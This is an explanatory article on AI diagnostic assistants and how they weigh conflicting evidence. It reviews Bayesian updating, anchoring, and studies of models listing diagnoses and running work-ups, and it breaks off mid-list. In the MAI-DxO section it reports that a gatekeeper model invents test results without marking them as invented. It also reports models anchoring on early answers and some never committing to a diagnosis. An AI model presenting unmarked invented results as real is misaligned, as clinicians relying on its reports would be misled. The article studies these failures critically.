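# AI diagnostic assistants that weigh competing diagnoses: using them safely when the evidence conflicts

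## How doctors and AI assistants weigh several diagnoses at once

A diagnostic assistant is an AI system that suggests diagnoses or the next test to a clinician. Such programs date back to the 1970s. Most of today's run on a large language model, which is trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. A doctor can therefore describe a case in ordinary words and get back a list of possible diseases, a suggested test and a few paragraphs of argument. When the doctor adds new results, the assistant revises its list.

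The assistant's argument reads much like a colleague's note. That makes the assistant easy to use, but it also makes its advice hard to judge when the evidence is contradictory, meaning that individual findings point towards different diagnoses or for and against the same one. Judging the advice in such cases takes some knowledge of how doctors weigh competing diagnoses and of the rather different way a language model produces its list.

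### One case, from complaint to diagnosis

A man of 60 has had a fever for three weeks and tires easily. His doctor hears a heart murmur and feels a slightly enlarged spleen, and a blood count shows anaemia. No single finding is enough for a diagnosis, but together they suggest subacute bacterial endocarditis, a slow infection of the heart valves. Acute lymphocytic leukaemia could also produce most of them, as could rheumatoid arthritis with certain complications. The doctor writes down the three diagnoses in that order. A list of the diagnoses that could explain a patient's findings, usually in order of likelihood, is called a differential diagnosis, or differential.

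The doctor next orders a blood culture and a microscope examination of the blood cells, which might separate the candidates. Two days later, bacteria have grown in every culture bottle, and the microscope shows no leukaemic cells. Endocarditis is now well ahead of the other diagnoses, and leukaemia is less likely than before. The arthritis stays low on the list because neither result bears on it much. An ultrasound scan then shows a growth on one of the heart valves, and the doctor settles on endocarditis.

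*Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), by an expert committee of the US National Academies, describes diagnosis as a cycle in which doctors gather information, interpret it, form a working diagnosis, and repeat these steps if the diagnosis does not fit. Doctors can start treatment before they are certain, once they have reduced the uncertainty enough to choose well. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on the same cycle. It uses 304 published hospital cases, adapted so that the system starts with a summary of two or three sentences and must ask for any further findings before it commits to a diagnosis.

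### What a test result does to a probability

Rankings such as "well ahead" and "low down" can be expressed as probabilities. The pre-test probability is how likely a diagnosis is before a test result is considered, and the post-test probability is how likely it is afterwards. How far the result should change the probability depends on the test's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative.

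The likelihood ratio combines the two. It states how many times more probable a result is if the patient has the disease than if not. For a positive result it equals sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity); for a negative result, (1 − sensitivity) divided by specificity. Bayes's theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then takes a very short form:

post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

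Odds compare the chance that something is so with the chance that it is not, so a probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3. Suppose endocarditis starts at 25% and a test for it has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each (invented figures, for easy arithmetic). A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and the sum is:

1/3 × 9 = 3, or odds of 3 to 1, which is a post-test probability of 75%.

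In a patient who started at 1%, the same positive result would raise the chance of disease to only about 8%. People tend to forget the starting point. The National Academies give the example of phaeochromocytoma, a rare tumour whose textbook signs are headache, sweating and a rapid heartbeat. A doctor who sees all three in a patient with high blood pressure may well overestimate the chance of the tumour, because the signs match and it is easy to overlook how rare the tumour is.

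Newman and Kohn (2018), in *Cognitive Errors in the Diagnostic Process*, teach this calculation as a skill, which ends with comparing the post-test probability with the level at which treatment becomes worthwhile. But Elstein and Schwartz (2002), in *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, thought that probably only a minority of clinicians used the method in daily practice. They pointed out that Bayes's theorem describes how people should reason, not how they do. It is best used to check a judgement, whether a doctor or an AI assistant made it.

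### Anchoring and premature closure

Two departures from that standard, anchoring and premature closure, matter especially when results conflict. Anchoring means giving an early impression more weight than later evidence warrants. In the case above, a doctor would be anchoring if they thought of leukaemia first and then explained away the bacteria in the culture bottles as contamination. Premature closure means settling on a diagnosis and no longer looking for evidence before reasonable alternatives are ruled out. A doctor would make this error by diagnosing leukaemia from the anaemia and the spleen without ever sending the cultures. The two errors often occur together.

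Graber, Franklin and Gordon examined 100 diagnostic errors involving specialists in internal medicine in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005). They found the cases through autopsies that disagreed with the diagnosis, quality reviews and voluntary reports, then reviewed the records and interviewed the doctors when they could. Ninety cases involved injury, and 33 of those patients died. Seven errors were nobody's fault. In the other 93, they counted 548 contributing factors, almost six per case. System failures, such as poor procedures or communication, contributed to 65% of the cases, and cognitive failures contributed to 74%. Premature closure was the most common cognitive factor, while faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

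That last result matters to anyone buying an AI assistant, because a language model's most obvious strength is how much it can recall, and lack of knowledge seldom caused the errors in these cases. An assistant would have to help the doctor weigh the diagnoses, for instance by continuing to show alternatives that the doctor had dropped.

Because the series began from known errors, it cannot show how often doctors err. Typical estimates put the rate at 10% to 15%, according to AHRQ PSNet, the patient-safety site of a US government health agency. Reviewers who know that a diagnosis was wrong may also more easily conclude that the doctor stopped too soon. In a later and larger study, *Diagnostic Error in Medicine*, Schiff, Hasan and colleagues (2009) collected 583 errors from physicians through a short survey, given at 20 hospital lectures and by mail at two institutions. They sorted the errors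 by stage and found the most in testing (44%), followed by the clinician's assessment (32%). The two studies classify different things, so their results do not conflict, but premature closure is clearly only part of the problem.

### How a language model produces a differential

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It writes a differential the same way, so if it puts endocarditis at the top, that is because those tokens were a likely continuation of the case and the request. If "75%" appears in the answer, the model generated those characters too. The program didn't look up a stored 25% and multiply the odds by 9. The figure may still be a good one, and the network may do something resembling that calculation internally,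 but there is no table of diagnoses and probabilities for a doctor to inspect.

The token probabilities themselves look like a substitute. For a case description *c* and a diagnosis *d* made up of tokens *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the model's probability for the whole name is

P(*d* | *c*) = P(*x*₁ | *c*) × P(*x*₂ | *c*, *x*₁) × …

This is the probability of a string of words, though, so a disease with a short or familiar name can score well for reasons unrelated to the patient. Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, tested how well such scores separate correct diagnoses from incorrect ones. They took 392 published case reports and the ten-item differentials that GPT-4, Bard and LLaMA2 had produced for them in 2023. A separate model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, then scored how predictable each diagnosis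 was after the case description. A randomly chosen correct diagnosis was more predictable than a randomly chosen incorrect one about two times in three (an area under the curve of 0.666, where 0.5 is chance). Within a single list, the correct diagnosis beat the average wrong one roughly nine times in ten, but it did not reliably beat the best-scoring wrong one, which is the comparison a doctor cares about. All four models are far behind those in use in December 2026, and the scoring model was very small even for its time. A stronger scorer might separate right from wrong better, but its scores would still measure the probability of the words used to name each disease.

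Developers can add a table that tracks the competing diagnoses. Nori and colleagues did so by prompting one model to play a panel of doctors, one of whom lists the three most likely diagnoses with a probability for each and updates them after every finding. The doctor using the system can then at least see how the probabilities change, although the model still generates them.

Earlier programs used scores that people could inspect. INTERNIST-1, which a group at the University of Pittsburgh developed during the 1970s, held profiles of more than 500 diseases and some 3,550 findings. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) gives the whole scoring scheme. Each finding in a profile had one number for how strongly it suggested the disease and another for how often patients with the disease had it. Alcoholic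 hepatitis, for example, gained 20 points if a biopsy showed Mallory bodies, a microscopic abnormality of liver cells, and lost 7 if they were absent. A disease also lost points for findings it did not explain. The program settled on the leading diagnosis once it was 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor. On 19 published cases with 43 confirmed major diagnoses, it got 25 right, 8 of them only tentatively, compared with 28 for the hospital's clinicians and 35 for the experts who discussed the cases in print. Because anyone could trace the points, the program's faults were easy to find. It counted closely related findings twice, and it could not undo a diagnosis when contradictory evidence came in later, which in effect built premature closure into the program.

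A consultation with INTERNIST-1 took 60 to 90 minutes. In *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference*, Miller (2010) recounts how he came to reject this "Greek Oracle" arrangement, in which the doctor hands over a case and waits for the verdict. Its successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), kept the disease profiles, which had taken about 50 person-years of work, and gave doctors quick ways to search them. Given the findings from the case above (a fever, a murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell measure), QMR produced 135 ranked possibilities, with endocarditis first and the leukaemia and the complicated arthritis among the rest. A doctor could also enter a suspected diagnosis and see which findings it explained, which expected findings the patient lacked, and which were worth checking next. QMR is no longer on sale. A language model will answer the same request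 far more fluently, but it has no such profiles for a doctor to consult.

### Three things "mirroring clinician reasoning" can mean

The title of a 2025 paper by Buckley, Conci and colleagues, *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, describes a goal that many developers would share. But saying that an assistant reasons like an expert diagnostician could mean several things, and evidence for one meaning does little to support the others.

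In the most modest sense, an assistant mirrors good clinicians if it reaches the same answers, which we can call mirroring in answers. Tests of accuracy measure this, but almost any internal process could produce it. *Counting Clues* (2025) describes a ranker that counts how often each diagnosis occurs together with the case's clinical terms in a large collection of text, then combines the counts in a simple probability formula. When choosing the likeliest diagnosis for a clinical scenario, it scored 44.5%, against 47.0% for LLaMA 65B, a 2023 language model that is very weak by current standards. The close scores do not prove that LLaMA was counting too, but they show that a system can score about as well without reasoning in any ordinary sense.

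An assistant mirrors a doctor's explanation when it writes what a careful doctor would write: a summary of the case, a ranked differential, the grounds for the leading diagnosis, and the grounds for and against the others. Reviewers can give these parts a combined score of up to ten points on the Revised-IDEA scale, which Hirosawa and colleagues describe. A high score means that the explanation is good, but it doesn't show whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer.

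The strongest claim is that an assistant mirrors a clinician's process, getting from findings to diagnosis by the same steps. The Pittsburgh group tried to achieve this by having Pople, the computer scientist, analyse how Myers, the physician, thought aloud over difficult cases. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, Myers recalls that people jokingly called the result "Jack in the box", after him. A version that reasoned from first principles became far too slow as the number of findings grew, and after a year the group gave it up for a more empirical approach. It is also hard to establish what the human process is. On the account that the National Academies adopt, doctors combine slow, deliberate analysis with fast, automatic and unconscious pattern recognition. If so, part of a doctor's route to a diagnosis is hidden even from the doctor, whose written explanation may leave it out.

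An AI assistant can make the same mistake as a doctor for a different reason. In *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) had language models interview simulated patients who had several conditions at once. In one experiment, each patient had two equally severe conditions, and GPT-5.6, a recent model though no longer OpenAI's strongest, identified the one causing the opening complaints about twice as often as the other. In a doctor, this would look like anchoring. But Kesmen and colleagues show that the pattern can also arise when a system treats diagnoses as mutually exclusive, so that it can only become more confident in the second by becoming less confident in the first.

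Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, found something similar in real intensive-care records. They asked models for a patient's risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours. With the current evidence held fixed, raising the earlier risk estimate in the prompt from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26.2 percentage points. This shift alone doesn't prove a fault, because under Bayes's theorem the new estimate should also depend on the starting point. There was stronger evidence of a problem when the main model, Qwen3-8B, saw its own previous estimate. Its error grew in 46.2% of 4,580 later assessments and shrank in 30.3%. The harm was smaller in most of the seven other models, but all eight were small open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the strongest assistants. Telling the model to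 consider the evidence first and warning it against anchoring did not restore reliable updating.

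## Choosing which diagnostic work to give the assistant

Diagnosing the man with the fever took several kinds of work. At the first visit, his doctor had little information and needed a list of possible diagnoses broad enough to include the dangerous ones. Then the doctor had to choose tests that would distinguish between them, recognise the disease from the results, and plan the treatment. A doctor or an assistant can be good at one of these jobs and bad at another, so an assistant's overall accuracy is a poor guide to which jobs to give it.

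Two studies from April 2026 had seemingly opposite results on how well AI models produce a differential diagnosis, and much of the difference comes from how the models were scored. In *Science*, Brodeur and colleagues reported that an OpenAI model, already superseded, listed diagnoses better than experienced doctors. In *JAMA Network Open*, Rao and colleagues reported that 21 models, some of them newer, failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time.

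### Listing diagnoses and choosing the next test

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, ran six experiments with o1-preview and o1, early reasoning models that generate intermediate steps before they answer. The largest experiment used 143 case conferences that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2021 and 2024. Such cases are difficult, and doctors have tested diagnostic software on them since the 1950s. The model received each case presentation all at once and wrote a differential, which two physicians graded.

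The model listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. Counting very close or potentially helpful diagnoses as well raises the first figure to 97.9%. Which figure matters depends on what the reader wants from a differential. The model did slightly worse on cases published after its training data ended (73.5%, against 79.8% before), but the difference could easily be due to chance, so there is no clear sign that it had memorised the answers.

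Brodeur and colleagues also asked o1-preview to choose the next test in 136 of the cases. The physicians rated its choice correct in 87.5%, helpful in another 11% and unhelpful in 1.5%. They judged each choice against what the patient's own doctors had done, so a good test that those doctors had not thought of could be rated lower.

The most useful experiment for a working doctor used the records of 76 real emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The full o1 model and two senior internal medicine physicians each wrote up to five diagnoses at three points in the patient's stay. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them, and when asked to guess, they mostly said they couldn't tell. The table gives the share of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

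| Point in the patient's stay | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was statistically significant at the first two points but not at admission. This is evidence that an assistant can help early, when there is little information. But both the model and the physicians worked only from text, without seeing the patient. Brodeur and colleagues also point out that emergency doctors often have to decide how urgent a case is and where the patient should go, which is a different task from naming the disease.

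A list of diagnoses can also be good on average and still leave out a life-threatening disease. In 20 teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues measured the share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses listed at triage. The median for o1-preview was 92%, which was not significantly better than for GPT-4, senior physicians or trainees. With at most 18 responses per group, the comparison could have missed a real difference. o1-preview had a far clearer advantage in written reasoning on the same cases, with perfect scores in 78 of 80 responses, compared with 28 of 80 for senior physicians.

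*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) evaluates AI agents, which are models that order tests themselves, on real emergency visits for chest pain. When three graders marked the same answers, measured accuracy differed by as much as 12.5 percentage points because the graders disagreed about partly correct diagnoses. The rate of dangerous misses, which are clearly wrong answers in time-critical cases, varied only from 27.3% to 29.5% across graders. A hospital comparing assistants should ask for this rate first, because it depends less on the grader and measures the error that does the most harm.

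Two smaller experiments by Brodeur and colleagues tested work done after the possible diagnoses have been listed. In one, o1-preview estimated pre-test and post-test probabilities for five primary-care cases that 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had also tried. It did about as well as GPT-4, and the clinicians' estimates varied much more widely. It was clearly more accurate than the clinicians on the post-test probability of cardiac ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. But five cases are too few to rely on, and a single probability estimate does not show how a model handles conflicting results. Script concordance tests, in which test-takers judge how far a new finding should change an existing suspicion, come closer to showing this.

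In the other experiment, which tested patient management on five written cases, o1-preview scored a median of 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using their usual reference works. Physicians using GPT-4 scored only 41%, so a model's score alone is weak evidence of how well a doctor will do with it.

### Why 21 models "failed" at the differential

Rao and colleagues tested AI models on 29 published teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the hospital group's own account of the study, the researchers gave each model the patient's age, gender and symptoms first, then the examination findings and laboratory results, with questions at each stage. If a model got the differential wrong, it still received the information for the next stage. Medical students graded the answers. All the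 models reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed on the differential more than 80% of the time.

The study's failure rate depends heavily on how it defined failure. According to *LLMs Fall Short on Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, a report on the study by the trade publication HealthManagement, full credit required every correct answer and no incorrect one. Peter Attia MD's *Clinical performance of AI models*, a physician's commentary, adds that the failure rate gave no partial credit. A model failed if it listed only four of five expected diagnoses, or if it listed all five plus a wrong one.

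Such a rule is much harsher on a list than on a single answer. Suppose a question offers six possible diagnoses, and a model judges each of them correctly three times in four (the six is invented, and the errors are assumed to be independent). The chance of getting all six right is

0.75⁶ ≈ 0.18,

so the model fails 82% of the time although three quarters of its judgements are correct. These figures are close to the published ones. Attia's commentary puts accuracy on differentials at around 75% when partly correct answers count.

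The headline contrast between "over 90% right" and "over 80% wrong" also appears to mix two measures. With partial credit, the models scored around 75% on differentials and roughly 85% to 95% on final diagnosis and management. Without it, they failed more than 80% of the differentials and fewer than 40% of the final diagnoses. The models did worst on differentials by both measures, so the weakness is probably real, but mixing the measures makes it look larger than either does on its own.

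Rao and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that the models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of scoring methods, repeats this as a finding of premature closure. The failure rate can't establish this, because a list fails whether it has one diagnosis too many or one too few, and an over-long list is nearly the opposite of premature closure. The errors would have to be mostly omissions to support the claim.

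Other researchers score differentials in ways that are closer to what a doctor needs. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model* (2026) reserves its lowest mark for a list that misses a critical diagnosis or a dangerous mimic despite the evidence available at that point. Its answer key also includes acceptable alternatives. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) awards one point for a correct diagnosis and half a point for a partly correct one. If the reference list has five diagnoses, only the model's five best entries count. The model also loses a point for each entry beyond ten or twice the length of the reference list, whichever is greater. This scoring penalizes a model for naming everything but not for adding one superfluous entry. That seems right for a doctor, who can quickly cross out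 an unlikely disease but may never test for one that the list omits.

Changing the scoring method can change which stage looks weakest. *AI Consilium* (2026) is a benchmark of second opinions like those a team of specialists would give. In it, 80.9% of 3,040 reports received the top mark for their differential, while the final conclusions and their safety were weaker.

The April studies also differ in their tasks and model settings. Brodeur and colleagues gave the model a fairly full account of a hard case and checked whether the right disease was on its list. Rao and colleagues asked for the complete list of possible diagnoses from a few early facts. They also switched off web search and optional reasoning settings where they could, while Brodeur and colleagues tested models built to reason. In Rao's study the reasoning models did better overall, averaging 0.76 against 0.67 on a composite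 score that rewards consistent performance across the stages. The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all older than the strongest in use in December 2026.

Susana Manso García, a Spanish general practitioner, lists further limits of the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026). The cases are public, so the models may have been trained on them. Grading by students is somewhat subjective, and the composite score has not been widely validated. She still considers the study well designed and takes the models' weakness in differential diagnosis seriously.

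The two results are compatible. An assistant's list will often contain the right disease but will also often differ from the complete list an expert would write. It is therefore a good source of additions to a doctor's own list, but not a reason to stop considering a disease it leaves out.

### Running a whole work-up: Microsoft's MAI-DxO

Both April studies gave the models information that someone else had chosen, but in practice much of the skill is deciding what to find out. Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has to make those decisions too. Nori and colleagues developed it alongside SDBench, their benchmark of 304 hospital cases.

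A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file, including the final diagnosis. It provides a finding only when the system requests it specifically. For example, it refuses an order for "blood work" but returns the numbers for a complete blood count. It doesn't interpret results or give hints. Physicians checked 508 of its replies and flagged eight as possible problems, but decided after discussion that none had given away the diagnosis.

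The simulated panel, on the other side, has five members. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a running list of the three most likely diagnoses. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. Dr. Challenger argues against the leading diagnosis by pointing out signs of anchoring and contradictory evidence, and proposes tests that could disprove it. Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper tests when they would be just as informative and vetoes expensive ones that would add little. Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

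After this debate, the panel asks more questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. It gets one attempt at the diagnosis and may commit only when its certainty exceeds a threshold. This stopping rule is therefore only as good as the model's calibration, which is how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. In the panel's first round, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of a poison taken in the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking it, and a toxicology test confirmed the diagnosis, at a total cost of $795.

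Nori and colleagues found the same pattern in other cases where the two systems disagreed. The panel often looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis and changed course, while o3 alone seemed to anchor on its initial impression. This finding comes from reading individual cases, so it doesn't measure how much each role contributes.

For comparison, 21 general physicians in the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience, worked through cases with the same gatekeeper. Another model graded the diagnoses using a scoring guide written by physicians. It marked a diagnosis correct if any shortcomings would leave treatment largely unchanged. Costs are estimates based on US prices, including $300 per visit.

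| Who or what made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, without reference works | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the lead over the physicians comes from o3 itself. Adding a single panel without a budget raised its accuracy by 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant, and cut the cost by 40%. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel. A buyer who already has a strong model can therefore expect the panel mainly to save on tests. That saving can matter, because across 200 cases the tests and referrals recommended by language models cost 3.2 times as much as those recommended by physicians (Cheng, 2026, *Care recommendations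 by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*).

The comparison with the physicians was uneven. The physicians could not use search engines, other online medical sources or language models, because the published cases and their answers are online. They were generalists, and nearly all of these cases would normally go to specialists. They also saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI figures in the table cover all 304.

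The choice of cases also limits the result. The journal picks difficult, instructive cases, and none of the patients turned out to be healthy or to have a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. An assistant that suspects a rare disease in everyone would do well on such a test but would cause many needless investigations in a general practice.

A less obvious problem is that some of the test results were invented. When the system ordered a test that the original case didn't report, the gatekeeper made up a realistic result that fitted the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. Nori and colleagues had first tried replying "Not Available", but that revealed that the system was on the wrong track. Inventing results avoids this, but it probably makes the evidence tidier than in real life. Real tests give false positives and false negatives, and a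 model that has been given the final diagnosis and instructed to stay consistent with the case is unlikely to invent a misleading result. MAI-DxO's accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that it can handle contradictory findings than Dr. Challenger's role might suggest.

### What changed in the peer-reviewed version

*Science* published the peer-reviewed study on 22 October 2026. This time the doctors could use textbooks and the internet, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). 凤凰网's Chinese-language report, *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), gives the new figures as about 83% for MAI-DxO and about 36% for the doctors, so the advantage fell from fourfold in the preprint to a little over twofold. Access to references may explain much of the doctors' improvement, though other changes to the comparison could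 also have contributed.

The researchers also added a second set of cases. In *SDBench*, their guide to the benchmark, Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe these cases as drawn from de-identified hospital records and closer in form to discharge summaries. Reuters reports that MAI-DxO outperformed the doctors on these too. This partly answers the objection that it was only good at puzzles from a journal.

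In one example from the new paper, a patient had been falling for months, bruised easily, and had bleeding gums and loose teeth. The newer GPT-5, working alone, investigated a nerve disorder with a series of tests and finally attributed the symptoms to a combination of factors. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with almost no fruit, tested the patient's vitamin C level, and diagnosed scurvy.

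The gatekeeper still makes up results for missing tests, and the study involved no live patients. Microsoft's researchers next plan to work with Beth Israel Deaconess to test the system on triage in emergency waiting rooms.

### Results on ordinary hospital patients

Rare cases exaggerate the gap between assistants and doctors, because few generalists have seen the diseases. The gap is smaller on ordinary emergency patients. In the Boston records, o1 led the two physicians by 3 to 20 percentage points. MIRA, a system from Heidelberg University Hospital, can choose among more than 85,000 tests, treatments and other actions. Its average accuracy was 87.8% on more than 500 emergency cases, against 78.1% for a panel of six physicians, according to *堪比内科医生，科学家开发医疗AI模型管理患者* (冯, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study in *Nature*. The patients' records were real, but MIRA took their histories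 from an AI program playing the patient.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison of recent models on hospital records. It tested ten models, including GPT-5.1, which scored best, and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, on the notes, laboratory results and scans of 539 patients at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Pairs of specialists established the reference diagnosis for 300 patients, more than half of whom had cases on which the models and the ward doctors had disagreed sharply. The researchers then calibrated three language models against the specialists' own marks and used them to score all the diagnoses.

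All ten models scored higher on average than the ward doctors for diagnosis and for the safety of the treatment that would follow. The best and worst models differed by less than 15%, although the most expensive cost 50 times as much per case as the cheapest, so the choice of model for reading a finished record may matter less than the prices suggest. However, Anthropic's models returned a diagnosis for only about 65% of patients, mainly because many records contained more images than those models accepted.

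The ward doctors had a harder task than the models. They made their diagnoses while caring for patients, and their notes often lacked a differential. The models received an organised record, and Bassett and colleagues had excluded patients whose essential tests were missing. They warn that some of the models' recommendations could still be dangerous, which a good average can hide. Newer models may do better than GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are no longer the strongest, but the doctors' task would still be harder.

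### Matching the work to the evidence

The evidence is strongest for using the assistant to give a doctor a second opinion on an existing written record. It is weaker the more the assistant decides what information to gather, and weakest where someone would be reassured if the assistant raised no concern. The table lists the tasks in this order. "Strong" means that researchers have compared models with doctors on real patients' records, not that patients did better.

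| Task | Evidence | Main gap | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting diagnoses from a written record | Strong: Brodeur and colleagues on 76 emergency patients; Bassett and colleagues on 539 inpatients | Someone else had gathered the information | Add to the doctor's own list |
| Naming the disease once the results are in | Fairly strong: over 90% correct in Rao's study; good results on hospital records | Many test cases are public or unusually complete | Check the doctor's conclusion |
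| Choosing the next test | Moderate: 87.5% correct choices in Brodeur and colleagues; lower costs with MAI-DxO | Mostly published cases; plain models may order too much | Ask for options and what each would settle; the doctor orders |
| Running a whole work-up | Moderate, in simulation: MAI-DxO and MIRA | Invented results or simulated patients | Supervised trials only |
| Planning treatment | Limited: five written cases in Brodeur and colleagues; safety scores in Bassett and colleagues | Some dangerous recommendations | Check a plan the doctor has made |
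| Estimating probabilities | Limited: five cases | Little evidence on conflicting results | Check the arithmetic by hand |
| Ruling out dangerous diseases | Weak: no significant advantage in Brodeur and colleagues; 27% to 30% dangerous misses in *Diagnosing Before the Answer* | A disease missing from the list may still be present | Keep with the doctor |
| Recognising that nothing serious is wrong | None from the preprint's cases, which included no healthy patients | False alarms unmeasured there | Keep with the doctor |

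## Presenting the case: what to disclose and in what order

A doctor writing up a case to get a second opinion from an assistant has to decide when to ask for a diagnosis, whether to mention their own suspicion, and how to pass on what colleagues or the patient believe. Each choice can change the answer even if the patient's findings stay the same, because a language model computes every word of its reply from all the text before it, including any opinions.

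### When to ask for a diagnosis

A doctor can ask for a diagnosis at the start and add findings along the way, or give all the findings and then ask. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 11 models. Its benchmark, MINT, splits 1,035 cases from exam questions and teaching material into pieces, such as the history, the examination and the laboratory results. The model received one piece per turn, over about nine turns. In the question-first version, it saw a multiple-choice question at the start and was told to wait until it had enough information to answer. It could answer at any turn and change its answer later. In the question-last version, it saw the same pieces in the same order, but the question came only at the end.

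When the question came first, models' first answers were on average 20.1 percentage points less accurate than their answers when the question came last. Models often answered long before the case was complete. GPT-5-mini gave more than 55% of its first answers within two turns. Med42-70B, an older model specialised for medicine, chose an option in 99.9% of cases before receiving any clinical facts.

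The table gives the accuracy of four of the models on 600 cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam, counting only the cases each model answered.

| Model | First answer, question first | Final answer, question first | Answer, question last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 93.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| Med42-70B | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.2% | 29.8% | 50.2% |

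The two stronger models recovered almost completely as more findings arrived. GPT-5-mini corrected a wrong first answer in 20.0% of these cases and did the reverse in only 1.7%. For Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 6.2% and 0.6%. Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. With a good assistant, the main danger of asking early is therefore that the doctor acts on the first answer. The strongest models of December 2026 are more capable than Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5-mini, and may wait longer or recover better.

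An instruction to wait can also keep a model from answering at all. When the question came first, Sonnet 4.6 never committed to an answer in 21.7% of the exam-style cases, even after the last finding, compared with 2.0% when the question came last.

Laboratory results were especially likely to prompt an answer. Fang and colleagues placed them at different points in ten-turn cases and recorded when GPT-5-mini first answered. It first answered on receiving the results in 75.0% of cases when they came at turn 2, 13.9% when they came in the middle, and 8.3% when they came at the end. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 36 cases, but the difference is large.

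A doctor can send the laboratory results with everything else and ask the question afterwards, because the timing of the question affected accuracy much more than the position of the results. Across four models, moving the laboratory results changed the accuracy of the first answer by between 0.8 and 6.5 points, and Sonnet 4.6 did worst when they came last. According to the paper's abstract, holding the results back prevents an accuracy drop of up to 23.3 points. But that figure matches a different comparison, between Sonnet 4.6's first answer when the question came first and its answer when the question came last, with late laboratory results both times.

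In practice, nobody can wait for every result before asking. At a first visit, the doctor wants a differential to help choose the tests, and Fang and colleagues call the question-last version "primarily an analytic control, not a realistic deployment protocol". The practical lesson is to give everything known so far before asking, and to ask again when more is known. The accuracy figures are also inflated because the questions came with answer options. When Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same cases without options in *ROUNDS*, average accuracy fell from 76.9% to 57.0%.

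### Whether to mention a suspicion

Doctors rarely present a case neutrally. They tend to say what they think it is, and a colleague would expect them to. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured what this does to a model's answer. They used 61 published hospital cases and 21 configurations of eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all since overtaken by newer models. Each configuration worked on each case 20 times under three conditions:

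- with the case alone;
- with the case and an expert's notes, which listed the correct diagnosis among several others and recommended sensible next steps;
- with the case and misleading notes, which left out the correct diagnosis and recommended steps that an inexperienced doctor might take.

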